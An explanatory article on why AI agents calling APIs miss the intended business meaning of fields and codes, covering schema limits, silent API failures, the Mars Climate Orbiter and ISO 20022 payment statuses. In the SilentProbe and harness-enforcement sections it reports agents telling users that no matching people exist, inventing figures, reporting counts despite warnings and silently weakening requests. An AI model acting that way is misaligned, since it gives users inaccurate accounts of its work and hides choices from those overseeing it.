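# When AI agents follow interface documentation but miss the intended business meaning

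## How an agent reads an interface, and what the documentation leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a function that usually wraps an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent can use tools to search a customer database or issue a refund.

To use an API, an agent depends on its interface documentation, which is everything the provider publishes about how to use it. This includes descriptions, worked examples and the schema, the machine-readable part that gives field names, types and permitted values. But the agent has to get the business meaning right, which is what a field, code or event (a message reporting that something has happened) establishes for the organisation that relies on it. An agent can follow the documentation, send a valid request,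 get a valid response and still refund the wrong sum or treat a payment as final when it is not.

### From the tool description to the answer

A developer defines each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its guide *Define tools* that its API adds these definitions to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation, so the model reads a tool as prose with a list of fields. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what each parameter means. Its example of a good description, for a stock-price tool, specifies the latest trade price, in US dollars, for companies on major US exchanges. Its example of a poor one, "Gets the stock price for a ticker", omits the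 currency and the time of the price.

Developers often write these descriptions to one of two standards. OpenAPI describes web APIs in a format that both people and programs can read, and the OpenAPI Initiative's *What is OpenAPI?* says it "removes guesswork in calling a service". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* calls an "open standard", connects AI applications to outside data and tools through programs called MCP servers.

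With the description in its context, the model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each argument. If the user has left something out, the model can ask for it or supply a value itself. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. Claude Opus is much more likely to notice the missing location and ask, while Claude Sonnet might send New York as the location and Fahrenheit as the unit. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais report that models tested on an earlier benchmark, NoisyToolBench, also tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking.

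A validator then checks the arguments against the schema. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and Anthropic also offers a strict mode that guarantees the model's inputs match the schema.

If the call passes, the server runs it and returns a result or an error. The model can use an error to correct the call and retry. But servers do not always return an error when they should. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored a filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code.

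Finally, the model reads the response and decides what it establishes. Even a correct response may have changed by then, because agent frameworks, the software libraries that run this loop, repackage a server's result before the model receives it. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 purpose-built test cases through four frameworks and found 13 divergences from what a downstream program might need. One distinction at risk was between an absent field and a field explicitly set to null. On an invoice, that distinction could separate "tax unknown" from "no tax". The count does not indicate failure rates in production, because Google's framework passed all the main tests and whether a divergence does harm depends on the program that reads the result.

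### What a validator can check

Anthropic's API and MCP both use JSON Schema, a common format for describing structured data, for their input schemas. Its validation rules mechanically check whether a value is a number or a string, whether it lies between a minimum and a maximum, whether a required field is present, and whether a value appears on a fixed list. Such a list is called a controlled vocabulary, or an enum when the schema declares it. If the provider gives the list only in prose, the validator can't check values against it. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) found that this is one way valid requests to commercial APIs return wrong results with no error.

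Descriptions in JSON Schema are annotations, which accompany the data but are not tested by any validator. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020), in *JSON Schema Validation*, acknowledge that structural validation "may be insufficient" for an application to use certain values correctly. They provide a "format" keyword for values that an outside authority defines, such as dates and e-mail addresses, but no such authority defines what "amount" means in one company's billing system.

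Take an invented tool, `issue_refund`, with a field called `amount`. The schema makes it a required number greater than zero, and the description reads "The amount to refund." A customer has paid an invoice of €100 plus 19% tax, €119 in all, and a user asks the agent to refund it in full. The agent sends 119. What the customer receives depends on a convention that the documentation never mentions:

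| What the server takes `amount` to mean | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Gross, in euros | €119.00 |
| Net, in euros (the server adds the tax) | €141.61 |
| Gross, in cents | €1.19 |
| Net, in cents (the server adds the tax) | €1.42 |

The request is valid in every row. The response may not help either, since the server may only repeat the number, as in "accepted, amount: 119".

A provider could tighten the schema. If amounts are in cents and the company never refunds less than €5, a minimum of 500 would stop this request, but not a €600 refund that the agent sends as 600. No range would distinguish net from gross, since both are ordinary refund amounts. Renaming the field to `gross_amount_cents` would help much more, but only because the model can read the new name, since the validator would run the same tests as before.

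Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, distinguish interface misuse, where a call violates the schema, from semantic misuse, where a call satisfies the schema but does not suit the task. Semantic misuse is a broad category that includes picking the wrong tool. In a pilot experiment, they gave one model the same tool contracts either as prose or as JSON Schema. With schemas, the mean number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, while semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The distinction is more useful than these numbers, because the model had only half a billion parameters and never completed a task. Some of the rise in semantic misuse may also be an artefact, since only calls that pass validation can be counted as semantic misuse.

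### Four causes of a wrong reading

If the customer in the example received €141.61, the agent understood `amount` differently from the billing team. The remedy depends on where the misunderstanding arose.

Perhaps nobody wrote the meaning down. The billing team all knew that refunds were net of tax, and the person who wrote the description did not think to mention it. Gaps like this are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared tool descriptions with the underlying code across 10,831 MCP servers and counted 1,285 cases of an undescribed parameter and 3,093 of an undescribed return value. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the cases, so the counts are probably rough. The only remedy is for someone who knows the missing meaning to supply it.

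A description may also address the point in words that could mean more than one thing. "The total amount of the refund" might include tax, or it might be the sum of the invoice lines before tax. Ambiguous wording is harder for a provider to find than a gap, because each reader tends to see one meaning and think the sentence is clear. Wang and colleagues flagged 3,572 descriptions as confusing even about what the tool does.

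The agent may also have misread correct documentation. In that case, the description said that the server adds tax, but the agent sent the gross figure anyway, perhaps because the note was several paragraphs away from the field, or because the refund APIs in its training data mostly took gross amounts. More documentation would do little to prevent this. A stronger model might help, or a check that makes the agent restate the field's meaning before it acts.

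The last possibility is that the agent correctly read clear documentation, but the system behaves differently. The guide describes amounts as gross, but a later change to the code made the server add tax. Wang and colleagues counted 3,449 cases in which a parameter's description did not match the schema or the code, which they attribute to developers writing the code first and the description as an afterthought. The agent can't detect a mismatch with the code by reading carefully, because it has the tool's name, description and schema but not its implementation. It needs evidence from outside the documentation, such as the customer's bank balance after a small test refund.

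### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, because software did not match the correct document it was supposed to follow. The spacecraft reached Mars on September 23, 1999 and disappeared during the engine burn that should have put it into orbit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) sets out the chain of events.

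On the way to Mars, the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to take momentum out of the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. Software on the ground calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the trajectory. The interface specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, and the navigation software treated the numbers as metric, so it underestimated every nudge by that factor.

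The navigators had read the specification correctly, but they could not tell from it that the programmers had not followed it. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blamed both the programmers and the testers for not using the specification properly.

The mission also shows that fixing a file's format can leave its meaning wrong. For the first four months of the flight, format errors and faulty data on the spacecraft's orientation kept the navigators from using the files. Engineers fixed those problems, and in April 1999 the navigators began using correctly formatted files that still contained values in the wrong unit.

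Within a week, there were signs that the files understated the effect of the thruster firings. The discrepancy was hard to measure because the navigators could detect motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it. The orbiter's own software provided a better check by doing the same calculation in the correct unit and sending the results to Earth, but the navigation team did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the error.

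The navigators noticed that something was off, but they handled it through e-mail and informal reports instead of the project's formal anomaly procedure. The board concluded that this helped the problem go unresolved. In mid-September the plan was for the orbiter's first pass to come within 226 km of the surface. Over the following week the estimate dropped to 150–170 km, and about an hour before the burn it fell to as low as 110 km, still above the 80 km minimum the spacecraft could survive. When engineers found the unit error six days after the loss and redid the calculation, they got 57 km.

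The board named the unit error as the single root cause, but it also listed eight contributing causes, among them thin staffing, poor training and the decision not to make a last course correction. The orbiter was lost partly because people had evidence of the error for five months and did not get that evidence to someone who would settle the question.

### Choosing a reading without telling anyone

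Semantic ambiguity exists when the available evidence supports two or more readings that would lead to different actions. If a company charges no tax, net and gross are equal, so it doesn't matter which one `amount` means. The evidence includes the system's behaviour as well as its documentation. The specification gave the Mars navigators no reason to doubt the unit, but tracking data from April 1999 onwards made a second reading possible. An agent that has only the documentation may therefore find no ambiguity where the system's behaviour would reveal one.

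An agent that recognises an ambiguity can escalate it by putting the question to a person or system with the authority or knowledge to answer it. It can also resolve the ambiguity silently, choosing one reading and acting on it without telling anyone there was a choice. A middle course is to act on its best guess and state the assumption.

An agent that silently guesses what a field means often does no harm, because many guesses are right. An agent that asked about every field would be more trouble than doing the work by hand. But silent guesses are hard to oversee. Someone in billing could correct a misreading of `amount` in ten seconds, but nothing prompts them to. The log contains a valid request and a success code, and the agent reports that it refunded the invoice, so the error goes unnoticed until a customer or an auditor checks the amount refunded. Even when the guess is right, the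 company does not learn that its documentation has a gap, and the next agent has to guess again.

Human approval does not automatically solve this. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show users the inputs before making the call. In the refund example, the approver would see "amount: 119", compare it with an invoice for €119, and approve. The request doesn't show whether the agent took the amount to include tax, so the approver can't check that. MCP also lets a server reply that it needs more input, but the server in the example receives a well-formed number in every required field, so nothing would trigger that reply. A more useful approval request would read: "Refund €119 including tax. The documentation does not specify whether amounts include tax."

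## Commercial search APIs: valid requests that return the wrong answer

In the refund example, an auditor could eventually compare the refund with the invoice. A wrong search result is harder to catch because the person who asked usually has nothing to compare it with. A wrong result with no error signal is called a silent failure.

In *SilentProbe* (September 2026), Li, Ye and colleagues measured silent failures on live commercial APIs. They start from four searches of one vendor's database of people, which differ only in how they give the seniority and the company size:

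| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four searches returned HTTP 200, the standard code for a successful web request, with no error message. This vendor's fixed list of seniority values includes `vp`, and its ranges use a comma, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. The search that found 28,417 people is therefore the correct one for vice presidents at companies of that size.

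The search for `vice_president` returned no results. The schema declares seniority only as a string, so the term passes validation, and a caller would conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

The search with a hyphen in the range found 160,884 people, exactly as many as the search with no range. The server had discarded the size filter and reported success, which is called a silent drop. If 28,417 is the correct count, about 82% of the records are for people at companies of the wrong size. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the empty result, and that seems right because a zero might make a careful reader suspicious, while 160,884 looks like an ordinary answer.

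### Comparing three calls to find a discarded filter

A single response can't reveal whether the server applied a filter. The method that Li and colleagues use, also called SilentProbe, therefore compares the responses to three calls:

- C is a base call that leaves out the filter under test.
- A is the base call plus a valid value for that filter.
- B is the base call plus a changed value, of a kind that a language model might plausibly send. For `vp`, the changed values include `VP`, `vps` and `vice_president`.

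For each response, the method records a signature, written sig, which consists of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five records. If the API rejects B, the error is honest, because the caller learns that something is wrong. If it accepts B, the signatures show what the server did with the changed value:

| Comparison | What the server did with the changed value |
|---|---|
| sig(B) = sig(A) | Understood it, so nothing went wrong |
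| B is empty and A is not | Searched for something that matches no records (silent empty) |
| sig(B) = sig(C) | Discarded the filter (silent drop) |
| None of these | Took the value to mean something else (silent coercion) |

In the searches above, call A sets the company-size filter to `51,200`, call B sets it to `51-200`, and call C sets no range. B and C both return 160,884 results, so the server discarded B's filter.

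Live databases change between calls (one query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042), so the researchers sent C twice and allowed for small differences. They also excluded any filter for which A and C matched, because a filter that has no effect when used correctly can't show whether the server discarded a bad value. This removed 42 of the 135 filters and other parameters they probed. Some of the 42 may be filters that the server always ignores, so the exclusion could hide real silent drops but could not create false ones.

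Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing: when nobody knows the correct output, they check a relation that correct outputs must satisfy. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* uses a different relation, which does not require a known valid value. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total:

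N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F)

A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and a search for vice presidents at all other companies should return counts that add up to 160,884, the total without the size condition. If the server ignores that condition in both searches, each returns 160,884 and the sum is twice what it should be. This check works only if the API supports "not", and records with no company size would break it.

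### What the schemas leave unchecked

Before sending any calls, Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enum, and 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, such as an enum, a format or a numeric limit. For 29.4%, the documents gave no description either. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema.

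Many of the unconstrained parameters need no constraint. A field for a person's name, for example, can hold almost anything. The defect in the `vice_president` search, a list of accepted values that appears only in prose, affected 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of parameters in the commercial endpoints from which the researchers drew their live tests. They suspect that many public schemas come straight from source code, which already contains the list, while people who write descriptions for agents by hand tend to explain the list in a sentence. If so, the problem may be more common in interfaces that companies write specially for agents.

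The researchers then tested live endpoints from 27 vendors and scored 219 changed values. The servers understood some of these values. Among the rest, none of the 111 changes to machine-checkable parameters failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 changes to parameters whose rules appeared only in prose.

This contrast is less striking than it looks because all the calls went through Monid, an aggregation layer that gives customers access to many vendors' APIs through one interface and validates each request against the schema. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, and those requests never reached a vendor. The zero therefore mostly shows that the validator works, and it doesn't show what the vendors would have done with the same bad values. The 44 of 61 does describe vendor behaviour, but the 61 cases are not independent because the researchers often tried several changes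 on one parameter.

The validator also gave much better error messages. All 113 of its rejections included the invalid parameter and its legal values, while all 14 vendor rejections read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent couldn't tell from them what to fix.

### When the documentation gives only an example

To test whether language models would send such values, Li and colleagues gave twelve models search requests in ordinary English. The tests used three fields for which the server accepted only certain terms, which the schema did not list. The researchers found the accepted terms by trying many candidates against the live server.

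One field's full description was "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The server recognised 18 terms, including `hr`, `it` and `support`, but returned nothing for `human_resources`, `security` or `customer_service`. In all 88 attempts, the models sent a term that the server did not recognise.

The descriptions of the other two fields spelled out the vocabulary, and the models failed on those fields in only 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" e-mail address, they sent the vendor's term, `valid`, 23 times out of 23. For vice presidents, they sent `executive` in 20 of 22 cases. `executive` is correct for this vendor, whose search returns nothing for `vp`, although `vp` is the right term in the people search at the start of this section. Models can evidently translate a request into an unfamiliar vocabulary if the field description includes it.

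Moving the department vocabulary into the schema as an enum reduced silent failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The change takes one line and worked for every model tested.

Neither number measures how often agents get the right answer in practice. The researchers chose departments whose obvious names the vendor does not accept, so 88 of 88 is not the failure rate for ordinary requests. A control request for marketing staff used a term that the vendor does accept. The 0 of 89 figure covers only silent failures as the probe defines them. One request was for engineers, but the accepted terms that the researchers list include none for them, so a model that has to choose from the list would probably send something like `it` or `product` and get plausible records for many of the wrong people.

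The researchers also had to hide most of the endpoint's 20 parameters. With all 20 visible, two models filled in a value on every call that they had no way to determine, such as the position in a list of result pages. Another model put an asterisk in every visible field, apparently as a wildcard, which the schema does not document. On average, the models filled 5.4 parameters for a task that needed three. Each extra field can trigger a rule that appears only in the prose.

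### What the users were told

An agent that gets no results does little harm if it reports this cautiously. To test whether agents do so, Li and colleagues ran 192 complete exchanges, from the user's question to the agent's answer, and used a separate model to classify the answers. Of these exchanges, 94 ended on an empty result. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12%, it invented a figure.

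One question was how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. One model replied, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another estimated 5 to 7 million, which must have come from memory because the search had returned nothing. In control exchanges where the search returned records, the models did not deny that such people existed, so the empty results caused the false denials.

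Most answers included a hedge. Some of the hedges were good, such as one that listed a wrong department value among the possible causes. But a hedge leaves the problem to a user who, unlike the agent, has never seen the API.

The agents retried with a different value in only 11 of the 94 exchanges, and none of these retries found the right records. One agent looking for information security staff tried `information_security`, then `security`, then `cybersecurity`. The accepted term was `it`, apparently because the vendor files security staff under a broader department, so trying synonyms for "security" does not help.

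Another agent dropped the department filter and got 42,619,384 records. This could have been a useful diagnostic, since getting millions of results without the filter and none with it is good reason to suspect the filter. But the agent would still have needed the vendor's list of department terms to find the right one. If it had reported the 42 million as the number of engineers, the agent itself would have silently dropped the filter.

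### Asking for certified cars and getting used ones

Li and colleagues repeated the model test with two more vendors, and none of the 355 tool calls silently returned an empty result. One vendor's documentation listed no values for its language field, but the models sent `en`, `es` and `fr` unprompted because these codes belong to a public standard.

The other vendor sold access to car listings. Its documentation read "Vehicle condition: used or new." But the server also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned, which usually means a used car that has passed an inspection and comes with a warranty. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts. The server returned 21 plausible listings for used cars.

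The researchers call this a semantic downgrade because the model weakens the request to the closest one that the documented vocabulary can express. Their probe cannot detect it, since `used` is a valid value and the server applied it correctly, so the results are neither empty nor identical to those of an unfiltered search. The call is wrong only in relation to what the user wanted, which the API traffic does not contain. A test would have to compare the call with the original request and account for "certified pre-owned" being narrower than "used".

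Adding the full vocabulary to the schema also reduced downgrades, from 23 of 179 attempts to 0 of 176. Without that vocabulary, `used` was arguably the best value available. An agent could send it and still serve the user well by explaining that the search could not separate certified cars from other used ones, but sending it without that explanation is silent resolution.

When the documentation gave an example ("e.g. 'executive'"), models invented terms, which returned nothing. When it gave what read like a complete list ("used or new"), they used only the listed values, even though the list was incomplete. Values from a public standard needed no documentation. Li and colleagues advise publishers who won't use an enum to write a closed list. This prevents the empty results but can produce downgrades instead, as the car listings show.

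### How far the results reach

Li and colleagues disclose that they are all affiliated with Monid, and point out that their findings reflect badly on the vendors behind Monid rather than well on Monid itself. That is only partly reassuring, because Monid validates requests for its customers and so benefits from evidence that validation prevents silent failures. The researchers have released their code and a record of each call, which makes the results easier to check.

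The sample is also narrow, since the agent tests covered only three vendors. Every call was read-only and cost two cents or less, so the study provides no direct evidence about agents that issue refunds or change records. Some of the models were old by late 2026. Newer ones might retry more persistently, but it is less clear that they would do better on the first attempt, because the vendor's vocabulary was not in anything the agents could read.

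*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech, provides independent evidence of such faults in 11 of 15 APIs. Ten public research APIs ignored a misnamed filter, 6 of the 14 the researchers could test silently returned fewer records than requested, and three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. The worst count was 691 times too large.

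Agents also received documentation for nine of these APIs with one filter name changed. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time with this faulty documentation. With the correct documentation, they were right 92.1% of the time. Given the faulty documentation, three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family did better than the open-weight models but were still wrong 57.8% of the time.

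Warnings alone did little to stop agents from reporting wrong counts. On a test service with built-in faults, the open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs. When the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, checked each count with the relation described earlier and warned the agent about failures, the rate fell only to 70.1%. Many agents mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. Telling them that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer brought the rate down to 18.2%, and withholding counts that failed the check brought it to 1.7%. Almost all the remaining answers were then "cannot be determined", so the check prevented wrong answers but did not help agents find the correct count.

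### Misreading a correct response

An agent can also send the right request, get the right data and read the wrong part of it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, distinguishes this from two similar-looking problems in which the agent never receives the field it needs, either because the API doesn't return it or because the wrapper around the API drops it.

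Fields with similar names are one cause of wrong answers. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk et al., 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real API responses. A hotel-booking API returned `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy` for each room. These fields held different values, and models sometimes picked the wrong one. An existing benchmark had removed ambiguities like this by hand, so its scores could not measure how well models handle them.

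Adding a schema of the response improved nearly all the models when they wrote code to extract the answer, by up to about 12 percentage points. The schema was generated automatically from a response, so it contained the structure and types, which help with finding a value in a long file, but no explanation of how `name` differs from `room_name`. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably out of date.

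An API may also return other records along with the requested ones. In *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), adding irrelevant material such as sponsored results cut the average accuracy of ten models from 59.8% to 47.0%. In one conversation, the user asked for quick recipes, and the agent correctly left the sponsored ones out of its list. When the user then asked for the fifth and seventh recipes on that list, the agent fetched two sponsored recipes instead, although each record had a field marking it as sponsored.

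The same benchmark includes a temperature setting whose description gives no unit. It lists "infer sensible default" as the desirable behaviour, which in effect recommends that the agent resolve the ambiguity without flagging it. That may be fine for a living-room thermostat, where 21 is obviously Celsius, but it would be a poor way to handle `amount` in a billing system.

### What strict schemas fix

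An enum shows the model which values exist but does much less to show which one applies. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, found many cases in which the model called the correct tool but got the business meaning of a parameter wrong. Most often, it chose the wrong value from a fixed list. In other cases, the agent had to link an article to a record and mark it as applied, but it left out the parameter that specified the relationship. The call succeeded and created a link with the wrong meaning.

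*Agentic Jackal* (2026) tested an agent that turned plain-English requests into queries for Jira, a program for tracking tasks and software bugs. The agent could look up every legal value, and this worked well. Its main remaining problem was deciding what a request meant, such as whether "bugs" means issues of the type Bug or any issue that mentions bugs, and whether a text search should cover the summary or the description. Three categories of misinterpretation accounted for 58% of failures on short requests. The requests gave no reliable clue about whether to search the summary or the description, so some of these "failures" are only disagreements with the benchmark's convention. In a real company, it would be good to ask the user which one they meant.

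Strict checking of parameter names helps, within similar limits. In the test with one altered filter name, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that a strict schema reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 28.6%. Most of the remaining errors involved APIs that take their filters inside a free-text query string, which a schema does not check. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for a correctly named parameter, checking parameter names did not help, and every answer was wrong.

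### Rewriting the descriptions

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the descriptions, since people write most of them hastily or for human readers. Better descriptions do influence agents. When Wang and colleagues offered models several servers that did the same job, the models chose the one whose description met the study's quality standard 72% of the time, against 20% by chance. But this measures which tool an agent picks, and a description that attracts agents can still omit whether amounts include tax.

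In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at whether agents also use the tools correctly. They trained a small model to rewrite tool descriptions using only the original text and the schema. On movie-database tasks, the new descriptions raised the share of requests that GPT-4.1 completed from 49.5% to 74.9%. On another benchmark with stronger models, the gains were only 2.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

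The paper's example of a bad description comes from an API that scores how walkable a location is. The text for its `format` field had been copied from an unrelated movie API and offered the choices "movie, series, episode". The rewriter corrected this and added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, and that the option for cycling data accepts only the string `1`, not `true` or `on`.

The latitude rule is safe because it holds for every map. The rule about `1` is a guess about how one vendor wrote its server. Guo and colleagues present it as a correct inference, but they acknowledge that the rewriter may sometimes add constraints that the server does not enforce, and they did not measure how often. This is a serious problem for business meaning, because a rewriter that has only the schema cannot learn that a vendor files security staff under `it`. It can only write a plausible list,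 and an agent that reads the list will have no reason to doubt it. Leaving the values undocumented is better than listing guesses. In SilentProbe, the enum worked because the researchers had tested its terms on the live server.

### When agents recover from bad documentation

Most of these studies looked for failures. In October 2026, Fan, Wang and colleagues tested whether every flaw in the documentation causes one (*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*). They studied skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts and configuration files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In 575 skills they confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, such as instructions that promise a feature the script lacks. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one.

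They then built 49 tasks, each designed to make the agent encounter one inconsistency, and had three models attempt each task three times. In 97 of the 441 runs (22%), the agent followed the flawed skill and failed in a way that a repaired version of the skill prevented. In 155 (35%), it encountered the flaw but still passed the relevant checks. In most of the other runs, the agent either failed with the repaired skill too or never used the flawed part.

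Repair helped some models more than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which recovered from flaws most often. Some repairs made results worse because they led the agent to take different steps. Counts of flaws, such as the thousands of flawed descriptions Wang and colleagues found or the 40.1% of API documents with a rule missing from the schema, are therefore a poor guide to how many tasks will fail.

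Agents often recovered here, whereas none of the 11 retries in SilentProbe succeeded. The most likely explanation is that a skill's script sits in the agent's own workspace, where the agent can read it, run it and inspect the output. An agent cannot see a commercial API's code, and an empty result looks the same whether the vendor has no matching records or does not recognise the term. Where a skill's instructions and code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. They did worst when the instructions described something that the code did not do, which accounted for 41 of the 97 failures.

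All three models in the study were relatively small, so stronger ones might recover more often. But the study is less reassuring about ambiguity. Each task needed a definite right answer that a program could check, and Fan and colleagues note that this probably left out the more ambiguous flaws. An agent can notice when two statements conflict, but "e.g. 'executive'" was a single statement with nothing false in it. A provider with limited time should therefore start with fields like that one, where a wrong reading produces no visible sign of a problem.

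## Payment status codes: what "settlement completed" does and does not say

In the SilentProbe tests, models sent the right language codes without any documentation because those codes belong to a public standard. A public standard also defines every payment status code, but banks use some of these codes in different ways, so an agent that knows the whole standard can still misread a payment's status.

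The standard is ISO 20022, a common format for financial messages. According to *Harmonised ISO 20022 data requirements for enhancing cross-border payments* (2026), a report by a committee at the Bank for International Settlements, 79% of large-value payment systems use ISO 20022 or have concrete plans to adopt it by 2027, as do 79% of fast payment systems, which handle instant payments.

### From the payer's bank to the payee's

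A credit transfer is a payment that the payer tells a bank to send. In ISO 20022's terms, the payer is the debtor and the payee is the creditor.

Suppose a customer buys a €400 bicycle from an online shop. The customer's bank checks the payment order, debits the customer's account and sends a pacs.008 message to a clearing system, which passes payments between banks. The clearing system forwards the message to the shop's bank, which credits the shop's account. An international payment may go through several other banks.

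Banks report progress in status messages, called pacs.002 when they go to another bank and pain.002 when they go to a customer. Software that uses a bank's API usually gets the same codes. Token.io's *ISO 20022 payment status codes*, the documentation of a company that connects businesses to many banks, reports that the vast majority of banks return either the four-letter codes or their longer names. These eight matter most here:

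| Code | What has happened |
|---|---|
| RCVD | The payer's bank has received the order |
| ACTC | The order has passed the technical checks |
| ACSP | The bank has accepted the payment for execution |
| ACSC | The bank has settled the payment on the payer's account |
| ACPD | The clearing system has accepted the payment |
| ACWP | The payee's bank has accepted the payment but has not credited the payee |
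| ACCC | The payee's bank has credited the payee |
| RJCT | A bank or the payment system has rejected the payment |

ISO publishes the codes as an external code set, separate from the message schemas. According to ISO 20022's *External code sets*, this allows quarterly updates to the codes without a new version of the message, and users must refer to the latest list. Checking a message against its schema alone therefore can't show whether a code is real or invented, and a code's definition can change while the messages look the same.

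### One name for two codes

ACCC dates from the *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* (2017), submitted by SWIFT, the cooperative whose network carries many of the messages between banks. The payee's bank might need to tell the earlier banks in the payment chain that it had credited the payee, and no existing code meant this. SWIFT named the new code AcceptedSettlementCompleted.

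ACSC and ACCC had the same name in ISO's list of November 2018. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which wrote the UK standard for apps that start payments from a customer's bank account, reproduces the list in *P9 • Status of payment* (2019). The two definitions differ by one word. ACSC means "Settlement on the debtor's account has been completed", and ACCC means the same for the creditor's account. In the bicycle example, ACSC means that the money has left the customer's account, and ACCC means that it has reached the shop's.

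The 2018 definition of ACSC also includes a warning that the code is for reporting the status of a transaction, "not for financial information", and that the sender and receiver of the message may use it only after a bilateral agreement.

SWIFT's *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* (2020) kept the warning and widened the usage, to make ACSC and four other codes usable between banks as well as with customers. The definition had previously mentioned only the payer's bank reporting to the payer. SWIFT added a payment system reporting to a member bank, and a bank reporting to an account owner that it has completed an entry on the account. When a payment system reports to a member bank, the entry would normally be on that bank's own account, not the customer's or the shop's.

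The wording may have changed again since. In a third-party copy of ISO's *external payment transaction status code* list, the definition of ACSC for a single payment begins "Settlement completed" and no longer specifies an account. The companion list for batches of payments, *external payment group status code*, still refers to the debtor's account. If the copies are accurate, ACSC now has two official definitions.

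Newer documentation gives the two codes separate names. Open Banking's *Payment Status* (2026), the current UK standard, adds "Debitor Account" to one name and "Creditor Account" to the other. But older names stay in use for years. *Error and status codes*, from the large Dutch bank Rabobank, gives both codes the full name "Accepted Settlement Completed". If a bank returned that name without the four-letter code, an agent could not tell which account it referred to.

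People who know the standard well also confuse ACSC and ACCC. One requirement in OBIE's proposal asks for confirmation that a payment has reached the payee but gives the code as ACSC. The detailed table further down correctly gives ACCC. A developer who copied the first version would build software that treats every debit from the payer's account as a credit to the payee's.

### A seller's agent receives ACSC

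In a hypothetical case, the bicycle shop uses an agent to dispatch orders and instructs it to release goods once the payment has settled. The agent calls a tool named `get_payment_status` and receives `ACSC` (AcceptedSettlementCompleted). It takes this to mean that the payment has settled and tells the warehouse to ship the bicycle.

Under the UK standard, the shop may not have been paid yet when a payment's status is ACSC. The customer's bank debits the account, then sets the status to ACSC, then sends the payment to the payment system, where it goes through more checks. The receiving bank can still reject the payment, for example because the receiving account has closed, or block the funds, in which case they go neither to the shop nor back to the customer. Open Banking therefore does not list ACSC as a terminal, or final, status.

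In the United Arab Emirates, the bank may only have earmarked the funds when a payment's status is ACSC, according to Open Finance UAE's *Payment Status Information*. Nebras' *Payment Status v2.1*, a guide for developers there, warns that ACSC "does not guarantee the creditor side is complete".

Shipping at ACSC is not necessarily a mistake, though. In figures OBIE collected, about 4% of payments failed before the payer's bank sent them, and only 0.23% (about one in 435) failed afterwards. OBIE considered a completed debit enough evidence that a payment would succeed, and one of its use cases was a merchant who wants to know when to release goods. The 0.23% covers all bank payments in the years before 2019. The rate is probably lower for an established shop, since a closed account or wrong account number is unlikely to be a problem there.

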